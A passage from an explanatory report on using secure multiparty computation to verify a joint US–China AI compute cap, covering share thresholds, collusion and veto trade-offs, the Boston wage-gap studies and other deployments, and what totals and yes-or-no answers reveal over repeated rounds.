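To add secrets, each party adds its own shares, as with additive pieces. The results lie on a new parabola, so any three parties can open the sum. The rule for positions 1, 2 and 3 gives 24 − 24 + 9 = 9.

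Multiplication needs five shares instead of three. If each party multiplies its two shares, the results lie on the product of the two parabolas, which has an x⁴ term and so takes five points to determine. With all five, the rule gives 5·2 − 10·7 + 10·0 − 5·6 + 0 = −90, which is 9 on the clock, the same as 4 · 5 = 20. The three-share rule would incorrectly give 7.

The parties also have to keep the product secret and get its shares back onto a parabola. They prepare a random number r in advance and share it twice, once on a parabola and once on a curve with an x⁴ term. They use the second set of shares to publish the product minus r, and each party adds the published number to its parabola share of r. Publishing takes 2t + 1 shares, so all five parties must take part. A comparison with the cap contains dozens of these multiplications, so it stalls if any party is absent.

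### Exposure or a veto

With t = 2, neither the American pair nor the Chinese pair can read anyone's figures, but either pair can if the neutral party joins it. The other eight of the ten possible groups of three include members of both sides. With t = 1, the shares lie on a straight line, so either pair can read everything on its own.

The multiplication triples that the three firms could use would also partly solve the stalling problem. Multiplying with a triple only requires opening two masked numbers, which takes t + 1 shares instead of 2t + 1. All five parties still have to cooperate to prepare the triples, but they can do this weeks before anyone submits a figure, so a party that refuses at that stage can't be reacting to the result.

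| Threshold t | Shares that reveal a figure | Who could read it without the rival side | Absences that stop standard multiplication | Absences that stop it once triples exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Either pair | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | Either pair with the neutral | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | Nobody | Method doesn't work | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | Nobody | Method doesn't work | 1 |

Once the triples exist, the number of parties needed to read the figures and the number needed to block the result always add up to six when there are five parties. Requiring one more party to read the figures therefore means that one fewer is needed to block the result.

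The realistic options for the five parties are t = 2 and t = 3. With t = 2, neither side can block the result by walking out, but either side could read its rival's data with the neutral party's help. With t = 3, the neutral party's help is no longer enough, but either side can block the result. This veto matters less than it seems to, because a state that wants to wreck the check can already refuse to submit its own figures. A leak of site-by-site figures can't be undone, so t = 3 looks like the better choice for rivals, provided the treaty deals firmly with a party that stops taking part.

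### How many cheats a protocol can tolerate

These thresholds count parties that share what they know. If the parties may also lie, the classic limits are:

| Malicious parties | With five parties | What a protocol can guarantee | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than a third | 1 | Secrecy, and a correct result that nobody can block | Private lines between the parties |
| Fewer than half | 2 | The same, with a tiny chance of error | Also a broadcast channel, which shows everyone the same message |
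| Up to all but one | 4 | Secrecy and no false results, but any party can stop the run | Cryptographic assumptions, such as the hardness of a mathematical problem |

False shares show where the one-third limit comes from. If four parties hold shares on a straight line and one lies, the three honest points still line up, while any line through the false point passes through at most one honest point, so the others can identify the liar. With three parties, any two of the points lie on a line, so everyone can see that somebody lied but not who. Check codes or published commitments to the shares would identify the liar, which is how some protocols tolerate cheating by a third or more of the parties.

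With five parties, the strictest guarantee holds only if at most one is malicious, so it doesn't cover two allies who cheat together. Covering two would take seven parties, because fewer than a third can be malicious. Setting up a broadcast channel would be much easier than adding two parties. The parties could post signed messages on a public website that each of them copies.

No protocol can offer the best guarantee against every kind of collusion at once. *On Combining Privacy with Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation*, by Ishai, Kushilevitz and colleagues, shows that one protocol can keep secrets from a large coalition and also guarantee a result when only a few parties misbehave, provided the large coalition follows the protocol and only tries to learn secrets from what it sees. The parties first run a protocol that tolerates any number of colluders and outputs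 the answer in shares that no minority can read. If that run succeeds, they combine the shares to reveal the answer. If someone stops it, they start again with a protocol that relies on an honest majority and that a minority can't block.

A malicious majority can defeat this by deliberately stopping the first attempt, which moves everyone to the protocol in which a majority can read the data. Ishai and colleagues proved that no protocol with a fixed number of rounds avoids this problem for every computation when the number of possible spies plus the number of possible saboteurs is at least the number of parties. Five parties therefore can't count on such a protocol to keep figures from any three of them and also guarantee an answer that no two can block. If the parties store shares from one declaration round to the next, the limit holds however many rounds of messages they exchange, because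 if three parties can't read a stored secret on their own, they also can't recover it when the other two leave.

### When a party stops the run

A party with a veto may be able to see the result before deciding whether to block it. When firms X, Y and Z add up their figures, Firm Z can wait until the others have published their subtotals, add its own in private and learn that the total is 260,000. If Z then withholds its subtotal, X and Y don't learn the total. Had Z committed to its subtotal beforehand, it couldn't change the number but could still refuse to reveal it. Without an honest majority, no general protocol prevents a party from learning the result and withholding it from the others.

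A treaty can make stopping the computation pointless by treating it as a violation, but the parties then have to know who stopped. That is hard when messages travel on private lines. If the neutral party says that China never sent a share and China says it did, the other three can't tell who is lying.

The parties could instead post every message on the public website, encrypted for its recipient, by a fixed deadline. Everyone would then see if a message was missing. A recipient who received nonsense could reveal that one message and prove that the decryption was correct. But the website would hold all five encrypted shares of every figure, and a rival could copy them and wait for a quantum computer to decrypt them with. The parties would therefore need quantum-resistant encryption for the shares.

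After identifying the culprit, the remaining parties still need a way to finish the computation. If China's ally stops and the other four continue with t = 2, they have too few shares for standard multiplication. If they lower the threshold to 1, the United States and its ally can together read everything. A treaty should therefore name a reserve for each party from that party's side.

Some designers see the veto as an advantage. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, commissioned a design for JOCONDE, an MPC service that would let statistics offices analyze their data jointly. Talviste (2025), in *MPC-as-a-service system for official statistics*, notes that an organization that contributes data may also run one of the computing parties, which lets it halt the task. He considers this the strongest control over one's own data when combined with a protocol that tolerates a malicious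 majority. The veto is a bigger problem for a compute cap, because a state that halts the check deprives the others of evidence that it is keeping its promise, not just of a statistic.

### Counting allies as one party

If the United States and China would each always act with its ally, the five computing parties are effectively three: the American side, the Chinese side and the neutral party. One cheating side is then a third of the total, which rules out the strictest guarantee. Adding a second ally on each side would enlarge the panel without making it safer against either side.

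The rule for reading a number could also depend on which parties cooperate, not just how many. A declarer could split each figure into two additive pieces, giving one to both the United States and its ally and the other to both China and its ally. Reading the figure would then require one country from each side, so either member of a pair could be absent without stopping the check. The neutral party would hold no piece, so nobody would gain by bribing it, and it could run the public website.

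This arrangement gives each side a veto. It also makes spying easier, because China already holds one piece and could steal the other from whichever of the two American holders had worse security. Under Shamir sharing, China and its ally would still need one more share if t = 2 and two more if t = 3.

A fixed list of allies can also go out of date. If a neutral country joined one side's alliance, the parties would have to replace that country and secret-share any stored figures again.

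Refreshing the shares also helps against a spy who steals one share this year and another next year, and who could otherwise collect enough to recover the hidden number. To refresh the shares of 4, the parties add shares of zero, for example from the curve x + x². The US share changes from 9 to 0, China's from 7 to 2 and the US ally's from 9 to 10. The hidden number is still 4, since 3·0 − 3·2 + 10 = 4, but combining old shares with new ones no longer gives 4. In practice, each party would contribute its own random shares of zero, so that nobody would know the whole curve.

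### Finding neutral hosts

Jones and Geoghegan (2026) describe Divvi Up in *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here*. The service is based on DAP and has processed more than 4.5 billion reports in over three years, including some from Firefox. They say the hardest obstacle to MPC was finding an independent organization willing to run the second server, rather than any technical problem. The non-profit Internet Security Research Group, which operates Divvi Up, solved this by offering to run one itself.

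World, a project that identifies people by their irises, also uses outside operators. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* lists them as the engineering company Nethermind and university groups in Germany, South Korea and the United States. The foundation behind World runs no servers. These operators may be independent of World, but in a treaty between the United States and China, all three universities would probably be on the American side. An audit of World's protocol by the security firm Least Authority describes three computing parties, with a required majority of two. It describes protection only against honest-but-curious parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn more than they should, and rival governments would need stronger protection.

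In JOCONDE, the participants in each task choose the computing parties from an approved list. *Architecture of Secure Multi-Party Computation as a Service* (Zakatov, 2025), a thesis written alongside the project, calls for at least three independent computing parties per task and leaves each data contributor to decide whom to trust. Eurostat's *JOCONDE* gives the project's dates as April 2024 to March 2026. The project has produced a specification and a small prototype, so its rules for choosing computing parties have had little practical testing.

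In the five-party group with t = 2, each side needs only the neutral party's share to read the other's figures, so both would have reason to bribe, pressure or hack the neutral. Its computer security matters as much as its politics. It should not depend on either side for defense or technology, which rules out many countries. An international office could fill the role, but both sides would have the same reasons to target it.

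A larger panel can reduce the neutrals' power. Suppose five neutrals join the two pairs, making nine parties, with t = 3. A pair would then need to collude with two neutrals to read anything. Standard multiplication would need seven shares, so it could continue if either pair left. The extra messages would hardly matter for one comparison per round, but the parties to the treaty would have to find five suitable neutrals instead of one.

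### Shared suppliers

Parties that look independent may depend on the same supplier. Geoghegan and colleagues warn that if all the servers in a DAP system store unencrypted shares with one cloud company, that company can reconstruct the measurements. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* notes that designers often require the parties to use different clouds for this reason, such as Amazon for one and Microsoft for another.

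Renting servers from different companies is not enough when the suspect is a government, since Amazon and Microsoft are both American. If the neutral party in the five-party group rented its server from one of them and US intelligence could read that server, the United States would hold its own share, its ally's and the neutral party's, without the neutral party colluding. Those three shares are enough to read every figure when t = 2. China would have the same opportunity if the neutral party used a Chinese cloud.

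Shared software is a greater danger. Zakatov identifies the supplier of the data-preparation program as a single point of trust, because the program handles each figure before splitting it. The program could expose a figure without sending it anywhere. If a hidden flaw made its random numbers predictable, an attacker could predict the 3 and the 2 in the curve 4 + 3x + 2x² and recover the figure from the US share alone, as 9 − 3 − 2 = 4.

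Each state can avoid this by writing its own splitting program. For the rest of the software, Zakatov proposes open or independently audited code. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that a rival could hide a backdoor in jointly developed infrastructure, although it considers research on verification one of the more suitable subjects for cooperation. States could agree on the protocol and test data but write their programs separately.

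Bucknall and colleagues also describe a useful precedent in the Open Skies Treaty, which provided for unarmed observation flights. The observed country could inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply its own. A party running the computation could likewise let the others inspect its machine, or use one that they supply and it can inspect.

Sealed hardware can add protection if a computing party is hacked. JOCONDE's design runs the MPC programs inside secure enclaves, and Zakatov recommends enclaves from several manufacturers, since an attack on one is unlikely to work on another. Rival states would have trouble finding several manufacturers that both sides accept. Baker and colleagues suggest small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, but list them among the things that still need to be built.

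### Whether two states need a third party

The United States and China need MPC only if they share one cap, because under separate caps each can prove its own total. Announcing the joint total would let each state subtract its own and learn the other's exact figure, so the computation would have to output only whether the joint total was under the cap.

Two states can run the computation by themselves. With garbled circuits or authenticated additive shares, each state's figure stays secret as long as that state protects its own machine, whatever the other does. But either state can stop the run, possibly after seeing the answer. Cohen and Lindell (2017) note in *Fairness Versus Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation* that without an honest majority, it isn't always possible to ensure that everyone gets the answer, or even that either everyone gets it or nobody does, and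 two parties have no honest majority if one cheats.

A third computing party with t = 1 would remove the veto, but either state could read the other's figure with the third party's help, which is a bad trade for states that care most about secrecy. The loss of fairness without a third party is also less serious than it sounds. If one state sees that the two are over the cap and stops the run, the other will guess why, and the treaty can count a stopped run as a failure.

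The two states could also give a neutral party the much smaller job of decrypting the answer. Their computation would produce the answer encrypted with the neutral party's key, and the neutral party would decrypt it and announce it to both states. A state could still stop the run, but it would have to decide before it knew the answer. A corrupt neutral party could tell one state early, refuse to announce the answer or lie about it. The neutral party could publish a proof that it had decrypted the answer honestly. It would never hold a share of either state's figure.

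## What the Boston and Massachusetts wage studies showed

Employers in Greater Boston have used MPC since 2015 to add up pay data they would not show to an outsider. The city wanted to measure pay gaps from companies' own payrolls, which are more reliable than census surveys. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, which the mayor created in 2014, asked employers to report pay by gender, ethnicity and job level. Employers supported the idea but feared legal and commercial trouble if their figures got out.

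A trusted outsider would usually collect the figures and publish only totals. Lapets, Jansen and colleagues, the Boston University researchers who built the system, write in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* that at first nobody would accept the raw data. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024), a case study for the Open Data Institute, reports that candidates for this role worried about lawsuits against the employers and themselves. The council's director said it had searched for a method for more than a year. The university then offered a system in which no outsider would hold the figures.

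### Who handles what

Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues (2016) describe the procedure in *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application*. Each employer opens a web page and pastes its figures into a spreadsheet. For every cell, the browser picks a large random number, called a mask, and adds it to the real figure. It sends the masked figure to the university's server, along with a copy of the mask that only the council can decrypt. The server adds up the masked figures, and the council adds up the masks and subtracts their sum from the server's.

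This is secret sharing with two pieces per figure. In an invented example, three employers report pay totals in thousands of dollars, and all sums keep only the last six digits:

| | Employer 1 | Employer 2 | Employer 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real figure (only the employer sees it) | 5,200 | 3,100 | 1,700 | 10,000 |
| Mask (the council sees it) | 731,482 | 998,120 | 204,667 | 934,269 |
| Masked figure (the university sees it) | 736,682 | 1,220 | 206,367 | 944,269 |

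The council subtracts 934,269 from 944,269 and gets 10,000. In a later account, Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps*, an independent third party adds up the masks and sends the sum to the university, which works out the result. In both versions, the two organizations could recover any employer's figures by combining the data they hold.

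Anyone who copies the server's database gets only masked figures and encrypted masks. But the 2016 software encrypted the masks with 1,024-bit RSA keys, which are too short for long-term secrets, so someone who kept a copy might later be able to decrypt the masks and recover the figures. The server also delivers the web page that does the masking, so a dishonest operator could change the page to send the real figures. Pay totals from 2016 are probably of little use now, but an old list of a state's data centers might still be useful.

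The researchers tried existing MPC software before writing their own. One package needed several servers to stay online for the whole computation, and the council had nobody who could run one. Another service was ready to use, but three organizations ran it on servers outside the United States. Lapets and colleagues worried that American employers would not know what legal remedy they had if those organizations colluded. Because the university and the council ran the new system, employers could rely on US privacy law as well as the cryptography.

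### Ten years of collections

About 40 employers took part in the first collection, in 2015. The figures for later rounds come from Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Gender and Racial wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers*, from Lapets and colleagues for the exact 2017 count, and from Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) for the latest round:

| Round | Organizations | Employees |
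|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 69 | 112,600 |
| 2017 | 114 | 166,705 |
| 2019 | 123 | 140,000 |
| 2021 | 134 | 156,000 |
| 2025 (published January 2026) | 101 | 125,000 |

The 2017 round covered about 16% of the area's workforce, and the latest covered about 11%. More than 200 employers have signed the council's compact, which commits them to report every two years, so about half supplied data in the latest round.

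The latest round found that women earned 88 cents for every dollar men earned, up from 79 cents in 2023. The university's researchers point to more women in senior jobs and a 40% fall in men's average performance pay. But we can't tell from the totals alone how much of the change came from different employers taking part. A joint compute cap would have the same problem. If Firm Z left the group, the joint total would fall from 260,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents even if no firm switched off any chips.

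### What the statewide reports protect

In 2024 Massachusetts passed a law that requires employers with more than 100 employees to send the state a copy of the workforce form they file with the federal government. Boston University and the council then prepared statewide reports for the state's labor department. Boston University's *From Data to Policy* (2025) describes the system as the backbone of a mandate to submit "anonymized payroll data", but the state's own reports describe something different.

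Employers filed ordinary PDF forms, some of them handwritten. According to the Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *2026 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2026), the research team kept the files in a locked-down room, on computers that had never been connected to the internet. Software read the numbers off the forms, and the team corrected large errors by hand. The team did not use MPC until the statistical analysis. Before publication, it added small random errors to the results so that nobody could work out one employer's figures. The forms from private employers contain only counts of employees by job, sex and race, with no pay data. Those from state and local governments also give broad salary bands.

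| | Boston rounds | Statewide reports |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Voluntary | Required by law |
| What the employer sends | Masked pay figures | A readable form |
| Who could read one employer's data | Only the employer, unless the operators collude | The state and the research team |
| What MPC covers | Everything from the employer's browser to the total | The analysis |
| Who can correct a mistake | The employer, before the round closes | The research team |

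Employers still have some confidentiality, but it comes more from the locked room and the law, which keeps individual forms out of the public record, than from cryptography. According to the methodology, the team set up the software on its own computers, and the document describes no outside organization running part of the computation. If one team controls all the computing parties, MPC can protect the data against someone who breaks into one machine, but not against the team itself.

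Some employers did not submit data despite the legal duty to do so. The Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *2025 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2025) drew on 3,014 forms from private employers, covering about 40% of the private workforce. In 2026 the team received 2,294 submissions, could extract data from 1,962, and used the 1,526 that covered Massachusetts organizations. These covered about 760,000 employees, or 37% of the workforce subject to the federal form. A treaty organization that could read only six in seven of the declarations it received could not tell whether a country was under its cap.

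The state's arrangement does have the advantage that people can check the forms. The team compared each entry with the row and column totals on the same form and corrected any discrepancy of more than 20 people. It estimates that the remaining errors add up to at most 15,823 people, about 2% of the total. The deliberate random errors are much smaller, usually under 45 people per published figure.

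### Mistakes that nobody can see

In the Boston system, an employer that typed an extra zero would distort the total, and nobody else could find the entry. The web page warns about figures that look wrong, and employers can send a corrected spreadsheet until the round closes, usually after about two weeks. After that, Lapets and colleagues write, recovering from a mistake is difficult and often impossible. Even if an employer reported the mistake, the council could not simply publish a second total without that employer, because subtracting one total from the other would reveal its figures.

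Suppose Firm Z entered 600,000 H100-equivalents instead of 60,000. If the three firms computed their joint total, they would get 800,000 and know that something was wrong, but not which firm had made the mistake. If they computed only whether the total was under the cap, they would learn that it was not, and nothing would suggest a typing error. A range proof with a sensible upper limit for each firm would reject the entry before it was counted, but it would not catch 66,000 entered for 60,000.

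Firms should also be able to correct their figures, but only until inspectors choose which sites to visit. After that, a firm could use a correction to hide a false figure.

### Training and support

The project took two years from the first idea to the first collection. Himmelsbach and colleagues found that the computing took few resources and that most of the effort went into explaining the system to employers. The researchers chose a simple protocol that they could explain to executives and lawyers. They also had to deal with incompatible browsers, user errors and scheduling. The university and the council still run training sessions and workshops.

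Some employers asked the university and the council to sign non-disclosure agreements, even though the data each organization received was meaningless by itself. Lapets and colleagues suggest that a "non-collusion agreement" with financial penalties would protect employers better. Firms under a joint compute cap could sign such an agreement, but rival states would have no court whose rulings both were sure to obey.

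The secrecy also made it harder to improve the system. Ordinary web analytics tools would have weakened the privacy guarantees, so the team collected usage statistics through MPC too, as *From Usability to Secure Computing and Back Again* explains. If the council wants to ask a new question, the university has to write the code before a round opens, because nobody can change it afterwards.

Companies that run AI data centers have plenty of engineers, so they would have little trouble learning the software. Persuading their lawyers and security staff might take as long as it did in Boston, because their secrets are worth more than wage data.

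### A number that was too large

In 2018 the researchers adapted the system for the Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce, which wanted to know how much large companies spend with local minority-owned businesses. Nine companies took part over one week in March. The software accepted numbers only up to 2^32 − 1 (4,294,967,295), and one company needed to enter a larger figure.

The team had to raise the limit while the other companies' masked figures were already in the system. Changing only the limit would have corrupted them. For example, on an 11-hour clock, a masked figure of 3 and a mask of 9 represent 3 − 9 = −6, which is 5. On a 23-hour clock, they represent 17. Converting the figures requires working out which ones have wrapped around, without revealing any of them.

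The researchers did the conversion with JIFF, a general-purpose MPC library they had also written, and raised the limit to 2^40, about 1.1 trillion. The incident revealed that one company's figure was above the old limit. Lapets and colleagues say anyone could have inferred this from public earnings reports, so the disclosure did little harm.

A compute cap checked with 32-bit range proofs could run into the same limit. If a treaty counts in thousandths of an H100-equivalent, these proofs only cover amounts up to about 4.3 million H100-equivalents, and Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million in a single quarter of 2026. Under a cap of 20 million, a country that held 10 million could not prove its headroom with 32 bits, and asking to use a longer proof would reveal that it was more than 4.3 million under the cap. Using 64-bit proofs from the start would avoid this with almost no overhead.

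### A sugar beet auction and a tax pilot

In January 2008 Danish farmers used MPC to trade the right to grow sugar beets. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, who built the system, describe it in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*. Danisco was the only buyer of sugar beets in Denmark, and farmers didn't want it to see their bids because it could use them in later price negotiations. But Danisco also administered the contracts, so the auction couldn't go ahead without it, and hiring a consulting firm as auctioneer would have been expensive.

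Danisco, the growers' association and the research project therefore ran the auction as three computing parties. Each of the 1,229 bidders said how much they would buy or sell at up to 4,000 possible prices. The three parties compared hidden demand with hidden supply about 12 times to find the price at which they matched. Bidders traded about 25,000 tons of production rights, and the organizers later ran the auction again.

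In some ways the auction resembled a compute-cap check more than the wage studies did. Two of the computing parties had opposing interests, and the computation compared hidden totals, as an MPC check of a cap would. But any two of the three parties could have colluded to read the bids, and the protocol assumed that all three would follow the rules. Bidders also had little reason to enter false numbers, because a farmer whose bid to buy succeeded had to buy.

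Estonia considered MPC for catching tax fraud, where people have strong reasons to lie. In 2013 the president blocked a law that would have made companies report their invoices to the tax authority, partly because the resulting database would have held almost all of the country's business secrets. Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues built a prototype, described in *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System*, and proposed that the tax authority, a traders' association and a government registry center run it together. The program compares the total each company says it sold to a partner with the total the partner says it bought. If a buyer claims more than the seller declared, the program flags the buyer, and only then would the tax authority see the buyer's detailed records.

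The researchers estimated that processing one month of invoices would take ten days on about 20,000 euros' worth of hardware, compared with three days for the authority's existing system. Officials accepted that it would be more secure than current methods. The authority's risk analysts objected to showing their fraud-detection methods to the other computing parties. Parliament revised the law to give companies more time, the president let it pass, and the authority went ahead with a system that doesn't use encryption in this way. In both Estonia and Massachusetts, once a law required companies to hand over their data, the state collected it in readable form.

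The Estonian cross-check would be useful for a compute cap. Chip makers could enter how many chips they had sold to each country, and each country could enter how many it had bought. The computation would flag a country that declared fewer chips than the makers had sold to it, without revealing anyone's sales. It would not catch smuggled chips or a country whose own chip maker hid the same sales.

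### Where the comparison with a compute cap fails

Voluntary reporting is good enough for wage statistics, because an employer that stays out of the Boston study may shift the average only a little. A firm that stays out of a joint compute cap removes its entire holding from the total, so a cap needs a fixed list of declarers and an agreed response when one of them submits nothing.

The Boston protocol accepts whatever figures employers enter, and the researchers assumed employers would be honest. That was reasonable, because no outsider sees an individual employer's result, so employers gain no credit from a flattering figure. Under a compute cap, a firm that understated its holdings could buy more chips than the cap allows. Ten years of wage studies provide no evidence that firms would report honestly when they could gain by lying.

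The two operators also had no reason to collude. Both wanted the study to succeed, and either would have faced legal trouble and lost employers' trust if it had obtained the raw figures. The university now hosts the council, so one institution houses both halves of the data, yet employers still take part. A state would not let its rival fill both roles. Firms X, Y and Z would have been too few to meet the system's safeguard, since the server released no total until at least five employers had submitted.

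The wage studies also did not enforce a limit. Either operator could have changed a total undetected because outsiders had no way to check it, but neither stood to gain from doing so. Under a compute cap, a false total could let a group keep buying chips past the limit or wrongly force it to stop. The verifier would therefore need commitments and public proofs, which the Boston system did not have.

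## What totals and yes-or-no answers reveal over repeated rounds

Public proofs would have let outsiders check the Boston totals, but even a correct total can reveal the figures behind it. A United Nations (2023) guide for statistical offices distinguishes input privacy (hiding the data during a calculation) from output privacy (preventing anyone from working back from the result to the data). Commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and MPC provide only input privacy. JASON concluded that secure computation can't replace a review of what each published result discloses.

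### What a single total reveals

Any firm in a group can subtract its own figure from an announced total. In a group of two, this gives the other firm's exact figure. In a group of three, it gives only the sum of the other two figures, but two firms could pool their figures and calculate the third's exactly.

Protection therefore depends on how many contributors are neither the target nor working with the attacker. Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, measured this for average salaries, with the Boston studies as their model. If the figures are independent and follow the same bell curve, and n other honest contributors take part, a total reveals ½ · log₂((n + 1)/n) bits about the target. The spread of the attacker's guesses then shrinks to √(n/(n + 1)) of what it was:

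| Other honest contributors | Bits revealed | Spread of guesses that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything | 0% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 71% |
| 5 | 0.13 | 91% |
| 24 | 0.03 | 98% |

Firm X is in the second row when it tries to estimate Y's figure, since Z's is the only other figure it doesn't know. An outsider learns less because it has no figure to subtract. *On the generic structures of the protocols for quantum auction* (2026) puts the leak at 0.316 bits for three contributors and 0.015 bits for fifty, if every value in the range is equally likely.

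AI companies and data centers fit these assumptions poorly because they differ widely in size. If Country A had one site with 250,000 H100-equivalents and three small ones with 10,000 between them, opening its total of 260,000 would reveal the big site's size to within 4%.

### What changes between rounds reveal

Suppose Country A reveals a total of 260,000 in one round and 285,000 in the next. If a rival knows that the only change in between was one new facility, it can infer that the facility holds 25,000. If two had opened, the rival would learn only their combined size.

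A firm leaving the joint cap reveals as much as one joining. If Firm Z left, the drop in the total would be its holding. Baccarini and colleagues found that a second salary calculation leaks least when about half of the other contributors are new. Even then, it adds almost a third to what the first revealed. To keep the loss of secrecy about a salary under 5%, they recommend at least 6 honest contributors for one calculation and 8 for two. A joint cap can't replace half its members every round, and it would rarely have eight contributors.

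Rivals can also subtract what they already know. If a rival correctly estimates Country A's three largest sites at 120,000, 80,000 and 45,000 from satellite images and power data, the total of 260,000 leaves 15,000 for sites it can't see. One year's estimate would probably be too rough, since errors of 10% at each of the three sites could add up to 24,500. Comparing two rounds works better because the same errors appear in both and mostly cancel. If the three known sites look unchanged and the total rises by 15,000, the new chips are probably at other sites, unless Country A has swapped old chips for faster ones inside the same buildings.

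Subtotals make the problem worse. If Country A separately opened the sums for sites 1 and 2 (200,000), sites 1 and 3 (165,000) and sites 2 and 3 (125,000), anyone could add the first two sums, subtract the third and halve the result to get 120,000 for site 1. JASON cites a more general theorem by Dinur and Nissim that someone who sees enough statistics from a database can approximately reconstruct its records. Opening these sums doesn't break any commitment, so the treaty has to limit which sums Country A opens.

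### Searching for the total with yes-or-no answers

Announcing only that a country is under its cap reveals much less, as long as the cap stays the same. If the verifier can choose a new limit for each question, it can halve the range of possible totals every time. Starting with a range from 0 to 1,000,000, ten answers are enough to find Country A's total to within a thousand:

| Is the total at most | Answer | Width of the range that remains |
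|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | Yes | 500,000 |
| 250,000 | No | 250,000 |
| 375,000 | Yes | 125,000 |
| 312,500 | Yes | 62,500 |
| 281,250 | Yes | 31,250 |
| 265,625 | Yes | 15,625 |
| 257,813 | No | 7,812 |
| 261,719 | Yes | 3,906 |
| 259,766 | No | 1,953 |
| 260,742 | Yes | 976 |

Ten more questions would give the exact number.

Country A has some protection here, because only Country A can make a range proof for a new limit. But if negotiators propose lowering the cap to 250,000 and ask each country to prove that it could already comply, a country that declines probably reveals that it is above 250,000. Two treaties with different caps, or a cap that falls every year, would have a similar effect even if nobody intended it.

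In a joint computation, a participant can search for the others' combined holdings by varying its own entry, without changing the cap. This doesn't help Firm X if the firms publish their total, because X can find the others' sum by subtracting whatever it entered. If they publish only a yes-or-no answer, X can test a different limit on the others' holdings with each entry. Suppose the cap is 300,000. If X enters 130,000 and the group passes, the other two firms hold at most 170,000. If X then enters 130,001 and the group fails, they hold exactly 170,000. Ten well-chosen entries between 0 and 300,000 would tell X the others' combined holdings to within about 300.

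Spying this way would have serious consequences in official rounds, because some of the entries would put the whole group over its cap. Practice runs would have no such consequences, so the firms should rehearse with invented figures. They should also allow only one real run per declaration round, using figures that each firm has already committed to and that inspectors can check.

The usual security proofs for MPC don't rule out such searches. *BlindStep* (2026), which describes a protocol for reasoning jointly over private data, extends its guarantee to repeated runs only if the parties fix the public settings in advance. If someone chooses the next setting after seeing the last answer, the organization running the system has to limit the leak some other way.

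Even when the cap is fixed, a change in the answer reveals something about the total. Suppose Country A passes in one round under a cap of 300,000, opens a site that rivals estimate at 50,000, and fails in the next round. If nothing else changed, its earlier total was between 250,000 and 300,000. Every pass also limits how much can be at the declared sites a rival can't see. A rival that has already counted 245,000 knows those sites hold at most 55,000.

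### What the number and timing of commitments reveal

Rivals can count the commitments even if nobody opens a total. An extra commitment suggests a new site, unless Country A pads its list with decoys. Country A should also make a new commitment for every entry each round. If it republished 63 old commitments and replaced one, everyone would know which entry had changed.

Timing is harder to hide in a system that tracks individual items. The warhead prototype by Perry and Zhukov requires a country to send a commitment as soon as something happens to a warhead. A rival can't read the commitment, but it knows when the event took place. Perry and Zhukov accept that an observer could use satellite images to guess which commitments belong together, but they consider it unrealistic to watch every warhead. The rival also learns from challenges, because opening one record can reveal parts of the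 records next to it.

Data centers would produce a clearer signal, because they install servers in large batches. Country A would normally send about 89 updates a day. Installing 10,000 H100s in a week would add 1,250 updates, or about 179 a day, tripling traffic for that week. A rival could work out the size of the delivery from the increase.

Country A could hide the spike by sending the same number of updates every day, adding dummy updates when there are too few real ones. At 300 a day, the backlog from the delivery would clear within about a week, and making the proofs would take eight rented machines instead of three. But the records would lag behind events. Inspectors who found an unrecorded server would have to work out whether its update was still in the queue, and a cheat could falsely claim that it was.

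### Rules that statistical offices use

Statistical offices have dealt with this problem for decades, because a table of sales by industry and region can reveal the sales of a company that dominates its region. Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025), in the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*, divide the remedies into publishing less and deliberately adding errors. Both make the statistics less useful, so an office has to decide how much risk it will accept.

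sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, the handbook's chapter on business totals, describes three tests for whether a total is safe to publish:

- The minimum frequency rule requires at least a certain number of contributors, usually three.
- The dominance rule blocks a total if its n largest contributors account for more than k% of it.
- The p-percent rule takes the total and subtracts the two largest contributions. It blocks publication if the remainder is less than p% of the largest contribution.

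The p-percent rule assumes that the likeliest spy is the second-largest contributor, who can subtract its own figure from the total to get an upper limit for the largest. Here are three possible groups of firms, with k set at 90% for the top two and p at 10%:

| Holdings | Second firm's upper limit for the largest | Overestimate | Share of the top two | Dominance rule | p-percent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
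| 110,000; 90,000; 60,000 | 170,000 | 55% | 77% | Safe | Safe |
| 110,000; 90,000; 8,000 | 118,000 | 7% | 96% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 140,000; 120,000; 20,000 | 160,000 | 14% | 93% | Unsafe | Safe |

The handbook prefers the p-percent rule because the dominance rule tends to block safe totals, as in the last row. It also warns against applying the dominance rule to the largest contributor alone. If two firms hold 50,000 and 49,000 out of 100,000, neither holds close to 90%, but the smaller can estimate the larger's figure to within 2%.

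These rules would be hard to apply to a compute cap. An agreement between only the United States and China could never meet a minimum of three contributors. Raising the minimum would not solve the problem of outside knowledge. The handbook gives the example of a total for 100 companies, 99 of which publish their figures, so anyone can subtract those from the total to find the last one. The same could happen under a joint cap if satellites and financial reports revealed the compute of every member but one. Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, found no single best threshold, since a higher one lowers the risk but makes the results less useful.

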